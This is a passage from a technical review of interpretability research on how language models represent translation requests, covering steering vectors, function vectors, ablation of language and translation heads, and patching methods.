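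Scalena and colleagues see this as strong evidence that steering changes the activations in the same way examples do. The result does show that success with steering and success with examples have something in common at that point in the model. If steering had pushed every activation past the probe's threshold, the probe could not have separated successes from failures.

But a linear probe measures only one direction in the activation. Two activations can match along that direction and differ in every other, as (3, 0) and (3, 50) do if the probe measures only the first number. Some paragraphs may also be easier to translate in a human-like way, and the probe might detect this from the paragraph itself. Comparing the probe's predictions before and after steering would show how much of the difference was due to the vector.

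### Replacing instructions about format and length

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, extracted vectors directly from instructions. They took requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and made a second version of each that also asked for a certain format, such as JSON, a standard format for structured data. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the last token of request i, and xᵢ⁺ is the same stream when the request includes the instruction, the vector is

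v = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

They added the steering vector v at one layer and at every token position. For format instructions, they set the strength at each position so that the residual stream's component along v matched its average when the instruction was present. This should have made the steering about as strong as the instruction's effect along v.

The tests used twelve format instructions, along with requests to answer in a particular language, on four instruction-tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. Without an instruction, the outputs met the requirement by chance about 10% of the time. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. The written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%, so the vector was only a partial substitute. Combining the vector with the instruction noticeably helped two of the four models.

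Some failures were predictable, such as with an instruction to end the answer with an exact sentence. That sentence differs between prompts, so averaging over them removes it and leaves at most the general idea of ending with something specific. A request to translate into French suits a vector better because it is the same for every source sentence.

Steering was better suited to shortening a response than to setting an exact length. Stolfo and colleagues built a vector from general requests to be brief and added it at different strengths to Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. A movie plot that took 324 words without steering fell to 228, 203, 81 and then 23 words as the strength increased. Such a vector can't specify a limit of, say, three sentences, but it can help the model keep to a limit given in the prompt. For each limit from one to five sentences, Phi-3 complied more often when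 the vector was added.

A vector taken from an instruction can have the opposite effect from the instruction. The vector from "do not use this word" made the model more likely to use the word. The average change that the prohibition caused at the last token evidently contained the word itself, while whatever made the model avoid the word was missing or too weak. Stolfo and colleagues instead built a vector from requests to include the word and subtracted it, which worked.

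In Phi-3, the vector for the Urdu language instruction decoded to words such as "Pakistan", and the one for Hindi to "India". Similarly, one of Lasnier and colleagues' language vectors for Swahili decoded to "Tanzania". This is a loose similarity between different models, and it doesn't show that an instruction and a set of examples use the same attention heads.

### Function vectors from instructions and from examples

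Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the heads directly in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extended Todd and colleagues' method to extract function vectors from instructions as well as examples (which they call demonstrations). They used about 50 of the same short-task sets, leaving out a few whose answer format is hard to infer without examples.

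A large Llama model wrote the instructions after seeing examples of each task. The researchers kept the five instructions that worked best, ran the model on prompts containing them, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.

Like Todd and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues scored each head by its causal indirect effect. As a counterpart to shuffled examples, they replaced each instruction with text that was about as probable but carried no information about the task. The replacements were tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks. They averaged the scores because the top heads were largely the same with all three kinds of replacement.

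In prompts with neither instructions nor examples, instruction vectors built from the 20 best attention heads raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked better in models with further training than in base models. They did poorly in the base 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, apparently because the researchers added them at an unsuitable layer.

Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 best heads for instructions with the 20 best for demonstrations. The two sets shared seven heads in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and four in both versions of the larger model. This overlap is small but above chance, since two random sets of 20 would usually share at most one head. The Jaccard indices are 7/33 = 0.21 and 4/36 = 0.11, close to the 0.13 between language heads and translation heads in Gemma-3-12B.

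The best demonstration heads also scored much higher than the best instruction heads. The model seems to rely on a few heads for much of the task when it infers the task from examples, and on more heads when it is given an instruction.

The two lists of top 20 heads could overlap little even if many heads on one list only just missed the other. To test this, Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, choosing the heads with one kind of prompt and taking their average outputs from the other.

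| Heads found with | Average outputs from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Demonstrations | Ordinary demonstration vector |
| Instructions | Instructions | Ordinary instruction vector |
| Instructions | Demonstrations | Accuracy mostly fell less |
| Demonstrations | Instructions | Accuracy mostly fell more |

Vectors that combined heads identified using one kind of prompt with outputs from the other kind did worse than the ordinary vectors. Instruction heads filled with demonstration outputs usually kept more of their effect than demonstration heads filled with instruction outputs, except in base models tested on prompts with shuffled examples. If both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism, it should matter little which one had identified the heads. Vectors built from unrelated heads, or from the heads with the lowest scores, gave no improvement, so an arbitrary set of heads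 would not show this asymmetry.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part when the model learns a task from demonstrations, while the heads that matter for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. Judging by the heads' scores, instruction heads helped more in demonstration prompts than demonstration heads did in instruction prompts.

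Adding both kinds of vector together generally improved accuracy further, which suggests that they carry partly different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from stronger steering.

### What this means for sentence translation

Lasnier and colleagues derive their vectors from few-shot prompts, so the vectors capture what happens when the model infers translation from examples. An instruction may produce equally good translations mostly through other attention heads, so similar scores do not show that the vectors work the same way as the instruction.

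A useful experiment would be to try the less successful of Davidson and colleagues' two mixtures. A researcher could keep the attention heads that Lasnier and colleagues used, average the heads' outputs over instructed prompts instead, and steer with the resulting vectors. If the translations were just as good, the heads would carry much the same request in both cases. If the translations were much worse, the instruction would have to act through other heads as well.

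Results from short tasks are not enough to predict what would happen in translation. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their average effect over many tasks, and the overlap for translation alone could be larger or smaller. They also averaged the outputs at a single position and scored only the first token of each answer. They point out that function vectors are only one way to extract a task, so another method might still find a representation that instructions and demonstrations share.

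The effectiveness of steering also depends on whether a model has been trained to follow instructions. In OLMo 2, an open model with public versions from several stages of training, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample answers and again after training on preferences between answers. Vectors from the final version also worked in the base version. The same was true for two other base models, but not for the Llama 3.2 models. Stolfo and colleagues also steered base versions of Gemma 2 with vectors from the instruction-tuned versions, and in the 2-billion-parameter model these worked better than the base model's own. A model can apparently use such a vector before it learns to extract one reliably from an instruction.

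### Comparing steered and natural activations

Because a function vector is derived from examples, it might reproduce their effect even if it fails to reproduce the effect of an instruction. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this on two tasks, translating English words into Spanish with a Llama model and converting verbs from the present to the past tense with a Qwen model.

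The experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the ten example answers were correct or shuffled. The difference between the two activations at the last token shows how far correct examples naturally move the residual stream. If a function vector works by recreating the activation from the correct prompt, then copying that activation into the shuffled run should also work, and the vector should work without being longer than the natural difference.

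Shih and colleagues measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative. As a reference, they copied the activation at the last token from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Because this includes the final layer, the model gives exactly the answer that it would give after correct examples. They expressed the effect of each change c as a share of the reference gain:

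E(c) = average gain from c / average gain from the reference

| | Llama, English to Spanish | Qwen, present to past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at one layer | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Function vector shortened to natural length | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 82.4% | 54.4% |
| Four other directions at the same full strength | −31.6% to 8.5% | 17.5% to 66.5% |
| Length of the full vector relative to the natural change | 26 times | 77 times |

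The natural activation and a vector of natural length both had almost no effect. The effective vectors moved the stream 26 and 77 times as far as correct examples did. In Llama, the direction mattered, because no other direction of the same length worked nearly as well. In Qwen, three of the four other directions worked better than the function vector, including one from a different task. The function vector's success in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that it represents the past tense.

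The copied activation may have failed because Shih and colleagues copied it only at the last token and at one early layer. Heads in later layers still attended to the shuffled examples and could write their usual misleading output. A function vector also includes the outputs of some heads in later layers, which an activation copied from an early layer does not yet contain.

This also limits what the result implies for sentence translation. Lasnier and colleagues spread their vectors over many layers and got their best results with amplification factors of about 0.5 to 3, while Shih and colleagues used a factor of 10 for English–Spanish and 15 for the past tense. The sentence vectors are probably much closer to natural activations than these function vectors, but Lasnier and colleagues have not measured the distance. Comparing the steered stream with the stream after five real examples, layer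 by layer, would show whether the difference is small in the directions that affect the translation.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether a function vector's effect continues after the vector is removed. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it only a little later, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not converted the vector into a separate signal that could persist without it. The effect of a vector for a whole translation may be similarly short-lived, which would be one reason to add the vector again at every token.

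By contrast, Shih and colleagues built a case in which the model does go on to use what an edit changes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one step without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after a random edit of the same kind. When the next move was different, the result changed to match, so the edit had changed the state itself and not just pushed the model towards one answer.

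A function vector for the first version of this task produced the intended next state in 64% of cases. Only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that held the state, so it reached the same answers mainly by changing the activation in other directions. This difference was not apparent from the outputs alone, which were only slightly worse.

An equivalent test for translation would change something the vector should make the model respond to, such as a word in the source sentence. If equivalence vectors make the model preserve meaning, replacing "cat" with "dog" should change only the corresponding words of the steered translation. The steered model already translates many different sentences accurately, which suggests that this happens. This accuracy shows that the model uses the source sentence under steering, but not that the added vectors resemble the ones it would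 compute without steering.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

An average score can hide inputs on which a steering vector does nothing or makes the output worse. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), studied this in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun computed a steering vector for each set by subtracting the activation with the unwanted answer from the activation with the wanted one and averaging the differences over 250 questions.

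Some behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and for some questions the vector moved the model towards the wrong answer. Braun found that the size of the effect and the frequency of these reversals depended on how closely the individual activation differences matched their average.

| | Differences for three questions | Average | Mean cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.93 |
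| Behaviour B | (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.70 |

Both behaviours give the same vector, but for B it misses most of the difference between the two answers on the first two questions. Adding it there is likely to have a weaker or less predictable effect.

Separation between the two sets of activations also predicted success. Braun projected the activations for wanted and unwanted answers onto the line through their averages and measured the gap between the two groups:

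d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the groups' averages along the line, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Steering was more reliable when the groups were further apart relative to their spread. Braun's explanation is that one fixed direction is too simple for behaviours the model represents in a more complicated way.

These measures predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but not which individual inputs will fail. The probe of Scalena and colleagues comes closer to predicting individual failures, because it distinguished successful from unsuccessful steering in individual paragraphs. But it did so after the vector had changed the activation, so it would be more useful for detecting failures than for avoiding them.

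Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with different combinations of instructions, examples and ready-made answers. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and the seven kinds tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This result, like Davidson and colleagues' comparison of function vectors, shows that vectors don't have to be similar to produce similar results. It also suggests that much of the unreliability comes from the behaviour being steered, so a better prompt for extracting the vector may not remove it.

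Nobody has applied these measures to the sentence-translation vectors. Comparing steered and instructed outputs sentence by sentence would show whether the two methods fail on different sentences. If the failures were concentrated in the translation directions where the heads' outputs varied most between prompts, Braun's explanation would probably hold for translation too.

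## What happens when the heads are removed

The average outputs of a few attention heads can replace an instruction, but a model that receives the instruction might not need those heads. To test this, Lasnier and colleagues gave models prompts that included the instruction, zeroed the outputs of the top language heads, the top translation heads, or some of each, and scored the translations.

These heads were found using few-shot prompts. If a model used entirely different heads to follow an instruction, removing these should do little harm to its performance on that task.

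As a control, the researchers also zeroed an equal share of randomly chosen heads, for example a random 2% when the main test zeroed 1% of each kind. They drew new random heads for every generation so the comparison wouldn't depend on a single draw. A stricter control would use random heads from the same layers with outputs about as large as those of the heads being tested.

### Out of English and into English

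In Gemma-3-12B, removing 1% of either kind of head (about 8 heads) damaged translation substantially, and more than removing random heads did. Translation prompted by an instruction therefore depends on heads that were found using examples. The way translation failed depended on its direction.

| | Language heads removed | Translation heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English, quality | Collapses at 1% | Declines gradually |
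| Out of English, typical output | Several languages in one sentence | Repeats the source or translates it badly |
| Into English, quality | Declines gradually | Falls drastically |
| Into English, language of the output | Still English | Still English |

Out of English, target-language accuracy collapsed along with BLEU when the language heads were gone.

Lasnier and colleagues attribute the difference between translation directions to the large share of English in the model's training data. On this account, the model writes English by default, even without the language heads, but needs them to override that default and write any other language.

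Copying alone can't explain the pattern of English outputs. It could produce English from an English source, but a model that copied a French source would write French, and the outputs stayed English when the task was to translate into English.

Two other explanations are harder to exclude. The instruction is in English, which may push the model towards English regardless of its training data. The ranking of language heads is also less reliable when English is the target, so the researchers may have removed some heads that matter little. They could check this by removing the language heads found for English–French while the model translates French into English.

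Translating from French into Chinese would test whether English is the default. If it is, a model without its language heads should produce English, even though neither the source nor the requested language is English. If the model produces French, copying is the better explanation. Repeating the test with the instruction in French or Chinese would show how much the language of the instruction contributes. The test could also use a model trained mostly on another language, which should default to that language instead.

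Gemma-3-12B does not always fall back on English. When the researchers steered it with equivalence vectors alone, it turned some English sentences into Chinese or Spanish. Those vectors come from examples whose answers are never in the source language, which may make the model less likely to stay in English.

The default explains why language heads matter less for translation into English, but not why translation heads matter more. A possible reason is that French text after an English sentence is likely to be a translation, as it was for three of the five sentences steered with language vectors alone. English text after a French sentence could as easily be a comment or an answer, so more depends on the heads that carry the requirement to keep the meaning. Examples of the model's output when translating into English with these heads removed would show whether this happens, but the published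 ablation examples are all from English to French.

### Four sentences without their heads

These examples come from Gemma-3-12B with 1% of one kind of head removed.

| Subject of the English sentence | Translation heads removed | Language heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to cut carbon dioxide emissions | Identical to the reference translation | French, then Spanish, then English |
| Mice that used to be diabetic | Good French, without "he added" | Good French, without "he added" |
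| The main goal of science | One short French sentence that omits most of the source | English text that does not translate the source |
| Aristarchus on the Solar System | Sound French translation | French, then English |

The two outputs that change language fit the proposed division well. The one about Aristarchus begins in French, keeps the English spelling of his name, and then copies the rest of the source word for word: "said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". The one about emissions switches to Spanish for "carbon dioxide" and then copies the rest of the English. In both cases the model continues from exactly where the French stopped, so it kept its place in the sentence even though it lost the target language.

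These outputs also show that starting in French does not always keep the model writing in French. It apparently needs the language heads throughout the answer, which fits the finding that a token in the middle of a sentence depends on mostly the same heads as the first token.

Lasnier and colleagues write that removing even 1% of language heads leaves the model unable to generate in the target language, but three of their four example outputs begin in French. One of these, the sentence about mice, is entirely in French and keeps the meaning, apart from the missing "he added". Target-language accuracy can't distinguish these cases well, because the classifier gives a single label to an output that may be half French and half English.

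The output about science fails in the opposite way. It is a fluent English passage describing the scientific method that neither translates nor repeats the source. Here the model no longer preserved the source's meaning, although the researchers had removed only language heads.

With the translation heads removed, the model still translates the Aristarchus sentence soundly, and its only flaws are small, such as the English spelling of the name. Its translation of the emissions sentence matches the human reference exactly, including the French quotation marks and the title "M." ("Mr") before Hu's name, which the English sentence doesn't have. An ordinary translation is unlikely to match a reference this long exactly. The model may have memorised the reference, since FLORES-200 is public, or someone may have copied the reference into the wrong column of the table. Both are guesses, but either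 would make the example poor evidence about translation heads.

The sentence about science is therefore the only one of the four where removing translation heads clearly destroyed much of the meaning. Lasnier and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so more of them might be expected to show such a loss. The scores show that the translation heads matter, but "necessary" is too strong if the model can still translate some sentences without the top 1% of them.

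### Zeros and averages

How much of the damage comes from losing the heads' information, and how much from the zeros put in its place? An attention head's output on an input x is the sum of its average over some set of texts, μ, and a part that varies with the input, δ(x):

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, explains that setting the head's output to zero removes both μ and δ(x), while replacing it with the average removes only δ(x). Later layers have received something close to μ throughout training, so removing it is one reason zeroing can cause unusual activations. The paper therefore treats a large drop after zeroing only as evidence that the model needs the head under complete removal.

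Averaging is milder, but the choice of texts to average matters a lot. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that averaging deletes what varies across the chosen texts and preserves what they have in common. In translation, that could preserve the information a researcher wants to delete.

Suppose a language head writes (10, 2) to the stream when the model translates English into French, and (10, −2) when it translates English into Chinese. The first number is the same in both cases, and the second indicates the target language. The table shows what each method does during an English–French translation.

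| Replacement for the head's output | Value | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | The target language and the constant part |
| Average over English–French prompts | (10, 2) | Nothing |
| Average over both directions | (10, 0) | The target language |

Replacing a language head's output with its average over English–French prompts would preserve the information that the target language is French, because that average is nearly the same as a language vector. The model would probably keep translating well, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head was unimportant. The average therefore has to cover many target languages. Zeroing the output also avoids this mistake, but it puts the model in a more unnatural state.

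Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated that cost. They distinguish deletion, where the model loses information about the input, from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later layers. A constant can't contain any information about the particular input, so every constant deletes equally much. If one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must be spoofing. Li and Janson therefore searched for the least harmful constant:

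a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

Here L measures how far the changed output is from the normal one. The test used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives the apple to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did and 33.0% of the damage that averaging did. So for at least half of the components, nearly nine tenths or more of the damage from zeroing came from using zero as the replacement value. The choice of replacement also changed how the components ranked in importance. A more careful method swaps in activations from a sentence with different names, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zeroing, 0.83 with averaging and 0.91 with the best constant.

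The median component in such a test may contribute little to the task, so these proportions need not hold for the few heads that matter most, and there is some evidence that they don't. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares averaging with zeroing on the five heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Averaging these heads did about nine tenths as much damage as zeroing them, both on those problems and on arithmetic. Removing five random heads had little effect on most tasks. If translation heads behave similarly, averaging them would cause most of the damage that Lasnier and colleagues measured, but nobody has reported this test.

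Replacing the heads' outputs could also give more specific evidence than removing them. A researcher could ask the model for a French translation but replace the language heads' outputs with their average outputs on English–Chinese prompts. An accurate Chinese translation would be good evidence that the heads carry the target language, because general damage to the model wouldn't produce fluent Chinese.

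### Compensation by other heads

Ablation can also understate what a head does, because other components may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model that completes factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer than usual. Some late feed-forward blocks, which usually lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored most of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn that a component may be important even if removing it has little effect.

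Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single attention heads and ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the score of the right token with how far that score falls when the head's output is replaced. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3. The amount made up varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose instead of falling.

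Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Models rescale the residual stream before converting it to token probabilities, and removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the right token has a score of 6 before rescaling, of which one head supplies 1, and the stream has a length of 10. The rescaled score is 6/10 = 0.60. Without the head, it would be 5/10 = 0.50 if the length stayed the same, but 5/9 = 0.56 if the length dropped to 9. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they call this figure rough. They suggest avoiding zeroing, which changed the stream's length more than the other methods did, or holding the rescaling fixed.

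The gradual decline in translation out of English is hard to interpret because other heads can compensate for the ones removed. The translation heads may matter less in these directions, or they may matter just as much but have better backups. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could remove the top translation heads and repeat the patching search on the model without them. Heads that had little effect before the removal but a large effect after it would likely be backups. The collapse after removing language heads is easier to interpret because any compensation was too weak to prevent it.

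### From damage to function

If removing a head severely damages translation, the model depends on that head, but it may carry out the task elsewhere. A language head might only copy the name "French" from the instruction to the position where the model is writing. Removing it would then ruin the translation, even though the vocabulary and grammar are stored in other parts of the model. The examples support this reading, since a model without its top language heads can still begin a correct French sentence.

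Other heads can be just as important. Other researchers used ablation to show that translation also depends on the heads that match output tokens to source tokens, which the search of Lasnier and colleagues missed. (Projecting out a function vector, as Laiyk and colleagues did, leaves the same question open.)

Nor does beating a random control show that a head is specific to translation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this directly for six other tasks in five models. For each task, they identified a circuit, meaning the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contribute most to it. Removing a task's own circuit hurt it more than removing random components of the same types in nearly every task. They then removed the circuits of the other tasks and calculated

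gap = drop on a task without its own circuit − average drop on that task without another task's circuit

A large gap would mean that a circuit is specific to its task. The gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Removing a circuit for addition could hurt performance on a multiple-choice science test almost as much as removing the test's own circuit. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used averages instead of zeros.

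Their circuits consist largely of feed-forward blocks, which are much bigger than attention heads and shared by many tasks, so heads might be more task-specific. Removing the mathematics heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* barely affected general tasks, so those heads do seem more specific.

Lasnier and colleagues have some evidence that the damage isn't purely general. Removing one kind of head causes a different failure from removing the other, whereas the failures should be much the same if both kinds were simply needed for coherent text. The published outputs are also mostly fluent, even when they are in the wrong language or leave out most of the source.

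However, they report testing the ablated models only on translation, so the heads may also matter for other tasks. The language heads might serve any text in a language other than English, in which case a model without them would also struggle to continue a French newspaper article. The translation heads might be needed whenever an answer has to stay close to a text in the prompt, as in a summary or a paraphrase. Either kind might also help the model follow instructions in general. The next section covers tests on tasks within a single language, which can help separate these possibilities.

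## Whether the heads belong to translation alone

Several groups besides Lasnier and colleagues have searched for translation heads with their own methods. One also tested its heads on tasks within a single language. The searches produced quite different lists of heads, so a result about one list may not hold for another.

### Heads for translating single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied the translation of single words, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A typical prompt was

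English: "cloud" - 中文: "

where 中文 means "Chinese". They chose words whose translation is a single token and kept only those that the model translated correctly.

Each prompt had a counterpart with the same structure but no request for a translation. Some replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing". Others kept the language but changed the request, for example by asking how to "eat" a word in Chinese.

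They compared the two with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates a component's direct effect on the output. The model runs on the real prompt, but one head's output at the last token comes from the counterpart. All other heads keep their outputs from the real prompt, so no later head can pass on the change or compensate for it. Only the feed-forward blocks respond. If y is the right word's score before the model converts scores to probabilities, and ỹ is the score after patching, then

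effect = (ỹ − y) / y

Zhang and colleagues called a head crucial if its effect was larger than 1% in either direction. A head that lowers the score from 20 to 19.6 has an effect of −2%, so it qualifies. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 20 to every score would halve that effect without changing the model's predictions.

Fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024 heads were crucial, and most of these were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared over 60% of their crucial heads, and opposite directions, such as Chinese–English and English–Chinese, shared over 70%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral-7B also had few crucial heads. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, the version published at NeurIPS, introduces a more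 precise form of path patching and again describes a sparse set of components.

Zhang and colleagues then ablated the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the counterpart prompts. English–Chinese accuracy fell sharply as they ablated more of the crucial heads, but stayed within about 2% of its original level when they ablated random ones. The averages should not preserve the request to translate, because the counterpart prompts don't contain one.

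### From the heads to the translated word

The crucial heads differed in where they attended from the last token. Some attended mainly to the source word, others to the language names and punctuation that mark the task, and a third group to neighbouring tokens.

The feed-forward blocks before layer 15 had almost no effect on the right word's score. Crucial blocks after that layer changed it by more than 5%, and the last block changed it by 70%. Zhang and colleagues compared the blocks' inputs and outputs with the vectors the model uses to score each token. The inputs became more similar to the source word between layers 15 and 25, and the outputs pointed increasingly towards the translation from layer 15 onward. This suggests that the attention heads collect the word and the request, and the feed-forward blocks use them to find the translation. This interpretation also fits Todd and colleagues'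 conclusion that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers.

For translation from German or Russian into Chinese, the blocks' updates in layers 16 to 26 were more similar to the English word than to its equivalent in any other language tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model uses English as a bridge. Their main example is the single word "book". Comparing activations with token vectors also resembles direct decoding, which Bayazit and colleagues found to favour English. The middle layers might therefore contain a more neutral representation that only looks English by this measure.

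### Training only the crucial heads

If a few heads matter most for translation, training only those heads might improve it as much as training the whole model. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 on human translations. They trained the whole model, only the top 64 heads, or an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. The table shows BLEU scores on news and other general test sets.

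| | Before training | Whole model | Crucial heads | Random components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| German–English | 24.8 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| Russian–English | 20.2 | 25.8 | 27.8 | 23.7 |
| English–German | 13.0 | 27.9 | 27.6 | 22.7 |
| English–Russian | 12.8 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 15.8 |

Training the crucial heads worked about as well as training the whole model, and better for translation into English. The English–Chinese result is less certain because the paper gives two different BLEU scores for the crucial heads, 30.7 and 27.6. Training the whole model gave 30.3, and training random components gave 26.4.

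The number of heads is also uncertain. A head in this model has about 2.1 million parameters, so 64 heads have 134 million, but the main results list 270 million, which corresponds to 128 heads. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because in a separate comparison on Chinese–English, 64 heads reached 21.3 BLEU and 128 reached 21.1.

Training random components achieved between a quarter and two thirds of the improvement from training the crucial heads in these five directions. Much of what the model learned therefore didn't depend on training the crucial heads. It may have included simple behaviors, such as answering in the requested language and stopping at the end of the translation.

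Training the heads found for English–Chinese also improved translation between English and Czech or Japanese about as much as training the whole model. From English into Czech, for example, training these heads raised BLEU from 4.4 to 20.8, and training the whole model raised it to 20.2. This is further evidence that the heads are not specific to one language pair.

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 45.9% to 42.6% when they trained the whole model to translate into English, but was 46.0% when they trained only the crucial heads. It also stayed at 45.9% when they trained random components, so the result doesn't show that the crucial heads are unimportant for general knowledge. Changing few parameters seems to be enough to protect the model's other abilities.

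Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of single words needs to be extended to sentences. The fine-tuning results partly address this, because the heads found with words also helped with sentences.

### Where the lists agree

Lasnier and colleagues ran their own search on Llama 2 to compare their heads with earlier ones. Four of the five strongest heads that Zhang and colleagues found were language heads, and the eighth strongest was the third-ranked translation head. Wang and colleagues kept twelve heads for their refined vectors, and three of the top five were among the five strongest translation heads for English–Chinese.

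These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. Two random lists of five heads out of 1,024 would share a head only about once in forty comparisons. The paper doesn't give the rank cutoff for language heads, but even if the top 5% counted, five random heads would include one only about a quarter of the time.

Lasnier and colleagues name heads from two earlier studies, and no head they name comes from both. This may reflect how each group changed its prompts rather than a contradiction between their methods. Zhang and colleagues removed the target language from many of their altered prompts, while Wang and colleagues shuffled the translations but left the language visible. The first change should favour language heads and the second translation heads, as the overlaps show.

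This agreement supports the distinction between the two kinds of head, because neither earlier group was looking for that distinction. But the agreement covers only part of each list. Lasnier and colleagues don't classify the other two heads in Wang and colleagues' top five, and they found an effect close to zero for Zhang and colleagues' strongest head, head 8 in the last layer.

The missing head may attend to the name of the target language, which Zhang and colleagues' prompts included and Lasnier and colleagues' few-shot prompts did not. The head may also be missing because Lasnier and colleagues patched in each head's average output over many clean prompts. Averaging removes most of a head's output if that output is mainly information about the particular word being translated. Both explanations are guesses. Repeating the search with each prompt's own activation, and then with prompts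 that name the language, would test them.

### Heads that match words to their sources

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, describe attention heads that map tokens in the source sentence to tokens in the translation. When the model writes "chat", for example, such a head should attend to "cat". Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, explain how Liu and colleagues score each head, using sentences for which the matching words are already known:

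score = share of output tokens for which the head attends most to the matching source token

Fuxa and Macháček used the score to build a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. It uses the attention of a few heads in Gemma 4 to check whether the next word depends on speech that hasn't arrived yet. Together, the eight best heads attended most to the right source token 90% to 93% of the time, depending on the target language. With all 336 heads, this fell to between 66% and 68%, so the information is concentrated in a few heads.

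This score describes where a head attends, not how much its output affects the translation, but Liu and colleagues also showed by ablation that the heads matter. Lasnier and colleagues' search missed these heads in the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they attribute to the two searches having different aims.

Their use of averages probably contributed, because an alignment head's output changes with every word. For the same reason, a fixed steering vector is unlikely to be able to replace an alignment head, so a steered model presumably still uses its own alignment heads.

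### Swapping the source sentence

A few heads could pass on a request to translate while the model does the rest of the work with components it also uses for ordinary text. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues proposed an account of this kind in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (September 2026). An interlingua is a representation of meaning that doesn't belong to any one language. The researchers hypothesize that a model represents the source sentence with general features that it also uses for text in a single language, then writes the translation from those features. It would not need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages.

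To find the heads involved, they changed the sentence to be translated and left the request alone. Each prompt named the two languages and included two example translations. If r is a reference translation, p is a prompt with the sentence that r translates, and p′ is the same prompt with a different final sentence, the model's preference for the right source is

M = ln P(r | p) − ln P(r | p′)

They then estimated how much each head contributes to M. Patching every head separately would take too many runs, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the result from the slope of M with respect to the head's output:

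effect ≈ slope × (head's output on p − head's output on p′)

Suppose a head's output is a single number that rises from 1 to 3 when the prompt contains the right sentence, and M increases by 0.4 for each unit of output. The estimated effect is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Real outputs have many numbers, so the method does this multiplication for each one and adds up the products. The estimate can be wrong if the rate at which M increases changes a lot between the two outputs.

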